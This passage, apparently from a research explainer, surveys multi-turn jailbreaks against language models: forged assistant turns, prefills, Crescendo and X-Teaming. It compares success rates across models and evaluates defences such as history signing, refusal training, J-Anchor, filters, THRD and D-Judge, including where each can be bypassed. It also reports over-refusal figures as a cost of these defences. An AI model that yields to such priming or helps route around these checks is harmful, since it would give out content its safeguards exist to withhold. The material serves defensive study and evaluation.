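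The 70% for GPT-5 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often the attack could succeed. The test used only dialogues that had fully worked on gpt-oss-120b, so the figure isn't the share of harmful requests that GPT-5 would answer. But each dialogue had only one attempt, and nobody adapted it to GPT-5, so a persistent attacker might do better.

The program selected dialogues that gpt-oss-120b scored highly, and the same model judged the final answers. Raising the threshold by one point, from 4 to 5, cuts GPT-5's rate from 70.0% to 17.5%. The difference between the Claude models and the others is more reliable, because it also appears in the number of full refusals, which are much easier to recognise than degrees of harm.

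Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute this difference to Anthropic's safety training. That is plausible, but they tested the models from outside and couldn't separate the effect of training from that of any filters around the model. Another possible explanation is that dialogues developed on an OpenAI model work better on other OpenAI models, but Gemini's equally high rate makes this less likely. The researchers also conclude from 7 successes against 6 that the larger Claude model is no safer than the smaller one.

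An attack's success on one model is a poor predictor of its success on another. In the same study, dialogues that the program found by attacking one open model succeeded 92% of the time on a second and 8% of the time on a third.

Zhang and colleagues tested more models, 21, in adaptive conversations of up to 20 exchanges. They used Crescendo, X-Teaming and a combination of the two, and scored the responses with only the five-point judge. The combined attack's success rate ranged from 18.2% of requests with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99.4% with Ministral 3 8B, a small open model. It was 24.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 38.7% with GPT-5, 63.5% with Gemini 3 Pro and 82.4% with DeepSeek-V3.2. The models ranked in broadly the same order as in the other study, although the attacks were of a different kind and the models were mostly different versions.

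However, a low success rate for one attack can make a model look almost immune when another attack works much more often. On Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three attacks succeeded on 1 of the 159 requests, and another succeeded on 34.

### Attacks by people

Most of these figures come from programs that write the attacker's messages. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested defences against human attackers instead. Defences that had held up well against automated single-turn attacks failed against these testers. The paper released a dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), with 2,912 user messages across 537 conversations, an average of 5.4 per conversation.

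That result mattered at the time because safety tests rarely included conversations, so a defence could look strong without being tested on one. It is now mainly of historical interest. The dataset contains jailbreaks rather than every attempt, so counting its conversations doesn't give a success rate. The researchers left out the models' answers and any jailbreak that might contain sensitive information, which makes the release safer but means outsiders can't re-evaluate the answers.

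Replaying these messages on a newer model will probably underestimate what a person could do. The original testers could respond to what the model said, but a replay sends the same next message whatever the new model answers.

### Figures for the newest models

The newest commercial models in these comparisons were available by May 2026, and their developers have since released others. Success rates for old versions are a poor guide to new ones. Meng and colleagues found that a forged history that often worked on one Llama release almost always failed on the next.

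Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but readers can't easily compare them. *EvalSafetyGap*, which reviewed 373 studies and a smaller number of company and policy documents up to the middle of 2026, found no safety protocol that organisations apply consistently across the leading models. Protocols differ in what the attacker can do, how many attempts are allowed, who judges the answers and how the results are reported.

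A low success rate for single attempts doesn't show how often repeated attempts would succeed. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests at the first attempt, ten attempts could raise this to about 18%, provided that every request has the same chance of success each time. But if the model always answers 2% of the requests and never answers the rest, ten attempts will still give 2%.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate under several limits on the number of attempts, next to the rate for unmodified requests under the same limits. For attacks that take place over a conversation, the report would also have to state whether the attacker could withdraw a refused message, restart the conversation or supply forged turns, because two tests that both allow ten exchanges can differ in all of these.

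## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The film club's developer could try to protect the ending of *The Salt Ferry* in three places. The website could stop members from writing the assistant's side of the conversation, the model could learn to refuse even when its earlier answers lead towards a spoiler, or a separate program could read the messages and answers and step in. Real defences act in the same places, and researchers have tested most of these defences against only one or two forms of response priming.

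### Controlling what enters the history

An attacker can forge one of the model's turns only if the service lets them supply the model's side of the conversation, for example by editing the copy in their browser. A service can prevent this by storing the conversation itself and accepting only the user's new message. If it doesn't store conversations, it can attach a cryptographic signature, a code only the service can produce, to each answer and reject any history that no longer matches. The signature has to cover the whole conversation, because an attacker could otherwise rearrange genuine answers.

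Developers' interfaces are more permissive. Anthropic offers to keep the conversation on its own servers, but this can't prevent forgery while developers can still send their own history. Its newer models no longer accept prefills, though DeepSeek still offers them.

These measures don't filter by content, so they cause no over-refusal, but they take useful functions away from developers. If developers can't supply the conversation history, they can't show the model sample answers in the assistant's voice or move a conversation over from another service. Without prefills, it is harder to continue an interrupted answer or keep a long role-play in character.

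They also don't stop priming with real answers. In a Crescendo attack, the model wrote every answer in the history, so each one would pass any check of who wrote it. They don't stop a user from pasting an invented dialogue into an ordinary message either, and they don't protect an open model that the attacker runs.

### Training on primed conversations

Miao and colleagues suspected that forged answers work because safety training rarely includes conversations that already contain harmful text but in which the model should still refuse. In an earlier version of their study, they added such conversations to the training of Llama-3-8B. They collected 1,000 successful attacks on a larger Llama model, half with complete forged answers and half with outlines, and had GPT-4.1 replace each final harmful answer with a friendly refusal. They mixed in 2,000 ordinary conversations to keep the model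 helpful. They trained the model only on the final refusals, so it did not learn to write the forged answers.

With up to three attempts per request, the success rate fell from 92.5% to 8.5% for complete forged answers and from 76.0% to 2.0% for outlines. The harmful requests in the test were new to the model, but the same attack had produced the dialogues for both training and testing, so the model may have learned to recognise the attack's usual pattern.

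ActorAttack is a better test of whether the training protects against other attacks, because it leads the model through a real conversation about people and things related to the attack's goal. Its success rate fell from 78.0% to 34.5%, so training on forged answers evidently gave some protection against priming with real ones. This also supports the idea that gaps in the training examples help to explain why models fail to refuse. But the experiment had no comparison model trained on the same number of extra refusals to single requests, so some of the gain could come from more safety training of any kind.

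The trained model scored 1.3 percentage points lower on school maths problems and 0.8 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Miao and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which is a serious omission for this method because many harmless conversations contain text about something dangerous. For example, a novelist might spend ten turns on a poisoning before asking for the end of the chapter, and a model that has learned to refuse after such text could refuse that request.

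### Training the model to recover in the middle of an answer

Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can learn to interrupt a harmful answer with a refusal. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, used their recipe to train one component of a larger defence. The training minimises this quantity:

L = α E[ −log p(r | x, h_{≤k}) ] + (1 − α) E[ −log p(y′ | x′) ]

In the first term, x is a harmful request, h_{≤k} is the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and r is a refusal. Lowering this term makes the refusal more likely even after the harmful answer has begun. Half the time k is zero, so the refusal comes straight after the request, and otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100. In the second term, x′ is an ordinary request and y′ is the original model's answer to it. This term discourages the model from changing its behaviour elsewhere. The weight α is 0.2. The first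 term needed only 256 training examples.

Before the training, prefills of 10, 20 and 40 tokens succeeded with 81.5%, 78.8% and 68.5% of requests on Llama-3-8B. After it, all three succeeded with 0.6%. These prefills were well within the range of lengths used in training, so the result is weak evidence about much longer ones. Lyu and colleagues also found that this kind of training protects less well when the harmful text appears somewhere other than the start of the reply.

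Prefill attacks succeeded slightly more often against the complete SafeThinker system than against the retrained model alone, with success rates between 3.3% and 5.5%. The system uses a small classifier to sort requests into harmful, harmless and uncertain. It refuses the harmful ones immediately, sends the harmless ones to the retrained model, and combines the original and retrained models for the uncertain ones. The classifier is unreliable on prefills and labels many of them harmless or uncertain. However, the complete system blocked some other jailbreaks that the retrained model missed. For example, an attack based on nested fictional scenes succeeded 6.6% of the time against the retrained model alone and never against the complete system.

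The whole system scored 6.39 out of 10 on a test of general conversation, compared with 6.56 for the original Llama model, and its maths score hardly changed. Such tests contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they can't show whether a model has become too quick to refuse.

### Training for consistency

Unlike recovery training, which requires somebody to supply a refusal for each example, consistency training uses the model's own normal behaviour as the target. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of the method on prefills and other problems.

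The version that worked starts by recording the probabilities that the original model gives to the first token of its reply when there is no prefill, written p_clean. It then adds a prefill of T tokens and trains the model to give similar probabilities at every position along it:

L = (1/T) Σ_t D(p_clean, q_t)

Here q_t is the trained model's set of probabilities at position t, and D measures how much the two sets differ. If the model would normally open with a refusal, it learns to start that refusal wherever the prefill ends. An extra term with a weight of 0.1 also trains it on ordinary refusals.

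Gautam and colleagues measured how much a prefill increased compliance over the plain request. Before consistency training, the increase was 52 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 36 points for Gemma-3-27B. Afterwards, it was zero for both. The test used 50 pairs of requests and prefills, so the true figure could still be a few points above zero. The measure also misses models that comply with both the plain request and its prefilled version, because they show no increase. For the same reason, consistency training can't repair a model that already answers the plain request.

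Other versions of the training matched the model's internal activations or attention while it read the request, and they barely changed the result for Llama. A prefill comes after the request and can't change how the model processes it, so the training had nothing to correct. With one of these versions, the increase in compliance on Gemma grew from 36 to 80 points.

The successful version reduced Llama's MMLU score by less than one point, but MMLU is a knowledge test and doesn't measure how a model handles harmless prefills. A developer who starts a reply with a curly bracket wants the model to continue from it, and training a model to disregard planted openings could in principle make it less likely to do so. The training used harmful requests, which may limit this effect, but a test with ordinary prefills would be easy to run and more informative than an MMLU score.

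Training against one problem sometimes helped with another. Consistency training on ordinary jailbreaks also reduced the effect of prefills on Gemma, from 52 to 34 points. (The starting figure differs from the 36 points in the main prefill results for the same model, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.)

### Restoring refusal while the model writes

A provider can also leave the model's parameters alone and adjust its activations during a reply, as *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) does to defend against prefills. Yang, Zhao and Li measured two signals in open models, one associated with words of refusal and one with words for harm. Both weakened as the model read a prefill. By the end, the refusal signal had dropped to its normal level for harmless requests, but the harm signal had not. This broadly agrees with Kwon's finding that information about harm survives a prefill.

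The defence records both signals just before the prefill begins, at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If neither is unusually strong, the defence stays off. Otherwise it sets a target for the refusal signal and makes up any shortfall as the model reads the prefill and writes its answer. For a single refusal direction, the calculation is:

z* = ρ × max(z_refusal, z_harm)

correction at token t = max(0, z* − z_t)

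Each score z is the number of standard deviations by which a signal exceeds its average for harmless text. Suppose the refusal signal is 2 before the prefill, the harm signal is 1.5, and ρ is 3. The target is then 6, and if the refusal signal has fallen to 1, the defence adds 5. Yang and colleagues describe this as restoring refusal, which slightly understates the effect, because their settings of 2 or 3 for ρ put the target well above the original level.

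In the main tests on three models with roughly four to eight billion parameters, a short prefill succeeded on 54% to 89% of requests without the defence and on at most 3.8% with it. The defence reduced the success rate of 500-token prefills from between 83% and 94% to at most 2.5%. It protected a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, less well, and long prefills still succeeded on 11.5% of requests in one test set.

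#### The effect on harmless requests

Yang and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, which contains 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a similar set called OKTest. On XSTest, the refusal rate stayed at 7.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 12.0% to 16.0% for Gemma 4 and from 6.0% to 6.4% for Qwen3.5-4B. On OKTest, it rose by between 1.3 and 5.3 percentage points.

They present this as a major advantage over the method of Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, which reinserts the assistant's opening markers during an answer so that the model reconsiders it. One version of that method, which uses a probe to detect harm at the markers, appeared to refuse 60.4% of the XSTest requests on Gemma and 40.8% on Qwen3.5. When Yang and colleagues had another language model judge the same kind of test, those figures fell to 12.8% and 4.8%, slightly lower than J-Anchor's 15.6% and 6.8%. The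 claimed advantage over this version largely disappears, which shows that measurements of over-refusal can depend on the judge as much as measurements of attacks do.

J-Anchor depends on a step that determines when it stays off. Without that step, Qwen3.5-4B's score on difficult maths problems fell from 87% to 43%. The step is also a weak point, because attacks can succeed when it wrongly leaves the defence off. In a small test, Yang and colleagues combined Crescendo with long prefills. The defence switched on in 84 of 100 conversations, and only one of those ended in a harmful answer. It never switched on in the other 16, and 13 of those ended in a harmful answer. Crescendo without a prefill succeeded in 28% of conversations against the undefended model and 7% against the defended one. This is encouraging for a method designed to stop a different attack, but the result comes from one small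 model.

Some of J-Anchor's protection may come from disturbing the model's activations in any direction, at least on Gemma. Pushing Gemma's activations in random directions reduced the success rate of prefill attacks to 0.3%, almost as low as J-Anchor did. On the other models, between a third and a half of short prefill attacks still succeeded with random directions, so the choice of direction clearly mattered there.

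### Filters on messages and answers

Filters are separate programs that classify text as safe or unsafe, so they can protect a model without changing it. Their results depend on what text they read. Miao and colleagues tested several filters against Response Attack. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, received the entire conversation as one block of text, while OpenAI's moderation tool received only the user's last message. When the attack used complete forged answers on GPT-4o, Llama Guard 3 reduced the success rate from 94.5% to 48.0%, and OpenAI's tool reduced it to 53.5%.

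Access to the whole conversation therefore gave Llama Guard at most a small advantage, although the two filters differ in other ways. Miao and colleagues suggest that filters caught some attacks because the forged answers contained unsafe content. That can't explain the moderation tool's result, because it wasn't given those answers. The follow-up messages must often have been suspicious enough to be flagged on their own, unlike the film club member's request to complete a summary.

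A filter that looks for improbable text had no effect, because the dialogues read like normal conversation. Rewording the input with a program helped only modestly on GPT-4o, where complete forged answers still succeeded with 85.0% of requests.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one for the user's input and one for the model's output, both trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. In an automated test, the filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the refusal rate in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%.

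Their successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because a filter that sees only the answer can miss what it means. The system saves money by running a cheap check on all traffic and passing only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. It refused 0.05% of real traffic. These filters concentrate on a narrow set of subjects, mainly chemical, biological and similar weapons, which makes such a low rate easier to achieve than for harmful content in general.

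### When more context makes detection worse

It seems obvious that a detector should read the whole conversation if the attack is spread across it. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found that this can backfire. They studied GradSafe, a detector designed for single messages. It adds a short agreeing reply to the message and calculates the gradient, which shows how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. For unsafe messages, these changes tend to point in a similar direction, so the detector scores a message x by its similarity to that direction:

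S(x) = cos(g(x), g_unsafe)

Here g(x) is the gradient for the message and g_unsafe is the average gradient for known unsafe messages. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Sheta and colleagues computed it for runs of one, two or more consecutive user messages and used the highest value as the conversation's score.

They tested it on the 537 human-written jailbreaks in the MHJ dataset. A randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation 98% of the time when the harmless set was 183 conversations written by a language model. This fell to 76% when the harmless set was 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Guessing would give 50%. The cut-off that had worked on the artificial conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones as unsafe, which would have made a service using it close to unusable.

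The artificial conversations were short, polished and about subjects such as cooking and travel. Real users change the subject, get upset and ask about sensitive things. Many defences have been tested for false alarms only on tidy test sets, and this result suggests that the reported figures may be unreliable.

Among the real conversations, the detector worked best on one message at a time and got worse as it read more of them together. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to harmless messages diluting the signal from the few suspicious ones. The detector also failed on 149 successful Crescendo conversations. It was no better than guessing on short stretches of text, and on longer ones it tended to rate the attacks as safer than ordinary chats. This is probably because it reads only the user's messages, and in Crescendo most of the problematic content is in the model's answers.

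The results also did not carry over to another model, Qwen2.5-7B. The detector performed close to chance in every setting, though it did best when it read the full history.

### Keeping a running score

A conversation can be useful to a detector that interprets it instead of merging it into one measurement. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use a language model to make three judgements. It rates the user's latest message from 1 to 5, decides whether the conversation so far suggests a harmful goal, and decides whether the model's previous answer could help someone to reach one. The system combines them into a score for turn i:

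F_i = R_i + Λ(R_i) × Ω_{i−1}

Λ(R_i) = 1 − (R_i − 1)/4

R_i is the rating of the latest message, and Ω_{i−1} combines the other two judgements from the previous turn. The weight Λ is 1 when the message looks completely harmless and 0 when it has the highest rating. The history therefore counts most when the latest message looks harmless, which makes the defence well suited to response priming. The defence adds a penalty when the score keeps rising over several turns. Low scores lead to a normal answer, middle scores to a more cautious one, and high scores to a refusal.

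Ma and colleagues tested this defence on two small open models against X-Teaming, the attack that uses several language models to plan conversations. The defence cut X-Teaming's success rate on HarmBench requests from 100% to 4.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% for Llama-3-8B. Without the judgement about the whole conversation, the rate for Llama rose to 26.1%, and without the judgement about the previous answer, it rose to 17.1%.

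The order of the history mattered much less. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the history before the system read it, the success rate of another attack rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. They take this as evidence that the system uses the sequence of turns, but the differences are tiny, and nearly all the protection remained.

#### What it costs

The first drawback is that the extra judgements take time, about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 seconds with Llama on a single consumer graphics card. A five-turn conversation would therefore take one to two minutes longer. Better hardware would reduce the delay, but most of it comes from analysing the full history, which grows with every turn.

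Over-refusal on XSTest rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models, to 12.4% and 18.8%. The false alarms came mostly from single words such as "kill" in harmless computing questions. At the lowest cut-off, the system missed fewer than 3% of attacks but flagged nearly every harmless request.

After one refusal, the system refuses everything else in that conversation. This rule stops attackers from trying again, and removing it raised the attack success rate on Llama from 1.6% to 5.2%. But its effect on harmless conversations may be the defence's largest drawback, and XSTest can't measure that effect in long conversations because it consists of single messages. If the system wrongly refused 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another, it would have a 26% chance of shutting down a harmless conversation within 30 turns. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too strict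 for general use.

The check on the model's answer also runs only after the user has received that answer, so it can affect only the next turn. This is reasonable if harmful content builds up slowly, but it protects less when a single answer contains most of the harmful content.

### Misleading the attacker's judge

Automated attack programs such as X-Teaming use a judge to score each of the target's answers, then use the score to plan the next message. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to reword the target's answers, keeping their meaning but making them appear more harmful to such a judge. A separate program compares each rewrite with the original and rejects it if the content has changed.

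Suppose a program is trying to extract the ending of the film club's film and stops when its judge gives an answer the top score. The assistant says only that the film is about family loyalty. The defence rewords this to sound like a revelation, the judge gives it the top score, and the program stops even though the assistant hasn't revealed who sank the boat. If the score is high but below the maximum, the program may still base its next message on an answer that revealed nothing useful.

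On GPT-4o, this defence reduced the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks from 58.3% to 8.6%. Crescendo fell from 81.8% to 12.0% and X-Teaming from 73.0% to 17.0%. Gong and colleagues scored the target's original answer at the point where the attack ended, because the reworded version would have misled their own judge too.

They also tested other defences under the same conditions. Three filters that classify messages and answers separately reduced the average to between 40.4% and 48.1%. Two detectors designed to follow the whole conversation did worse, at 50.2% and 54.2%, which is further evidence that access to the history isn't enough. But the comparison doesn't include false-alarm rates with these figures, and a detector can always block more attacks by flagging more harmless conversations.

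#### Who it would stop

The defence interferes with the attacker's feedback, so its effectiveness depends on which model the attacker uses as a judge. In one set of tests, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 51.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% with GPT-5.4. Part of the benefit comes from attacks stopping too early. When the attack continued after reaching the top score, it succeeded with 30.8% of requests, still less than half the undefended rate.

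This defence should do much less against people, who can see when an answer contains nothing useful. Gong and colleagues also expect it to fail against attacks prepared in advance on another model, which would include many forged histories. If the target does produce a harmful answer, the attacker still receives the same information in different words.

The defence doesn't refuse requests, so it adds no over-refusal, but it rewords the answers every user gets. GPT-4's average score on a general conversation test fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, with larger losses in writing and the humanities. Gong and colleagues point out that a language model scored this test and that their defence is designed to mislead such judges. That may explain part of the drop, but a small model could also easily make GPT-4's answers worse by rewriting them. GPT-4's ability to follow precise instructions barely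 changed.

Rewriting takes 5.4 milliseconds per token, and an ordinary answer needs 1.5 rewrites on average to pass the check on meaning, which adds about four seconds to a 500-token answer. Because the check compares complete answers, a service presumably couldn't display them word by word.

### The defences compared

The table summarises the results for the three forms of priming. Arrows show the attack success rate before and after the defence, and a dash means there is no figure from the tests described above. The rates come from different models, attacks and judges, so they can't be used to rank the defences. "Openings" covers prefills and requests for a particular opening or format, but all the measured rates in that column are for prefills.

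| Defence | Real earlier answers | Forged turns | Openings | Over-refusal | Delay | Lost functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider stores or signs the history | No effect | Blocks them, except dialogues pasted into a message | No effect | None | Little | Sample answers and imported conversations |
| Provider withdraws prefills | No effect | No effect | Blocks prefills, but not requests | None | None | Fixed openings and continued answers |
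| Training on primed dialogues (Miao and colleagues) | 78.0% → 34.5% | 92.5% → 8.5% (complete answers) | – | Not measured | None | Slightly lower maths and knowledge scores |
| Recovery training alone (Fang and colleagues) | – | – | 81.5% → 0.6% (10 tokens) | – | None | – |
| Consistency training (Gautam and colleagues) | – | – | Added compliance on Llama: 52 → 0 points | – | None | Possibly ordinary prefills |
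| J-Anchor (Yang and colleagues) | 28% → 7% (one small model) | – | 54–89% → at most 3.8% (short prefills, three models) | Up 0 to 4 points on XSTest | – | Little change in maths |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58.3% → 48.1% (average of five attacks) | 94.5% → 48.0% (complete answers, GPT-4o) | – | – | – | – |
| THRD (Ma and colleagues) | 86.7% → 1.6% (Llama) | – | – | Up 2.8 points on XSTest | 15 to 22 seconds per turn | The rest of the conversation after any refusal |
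| D-Judge (Gong and colleagues) | 58.3% → 8.6% (average of five attacks) | – | – | None added | About 4 seconds per 500 tokens | The model's own wording, and probably word-by-word display |
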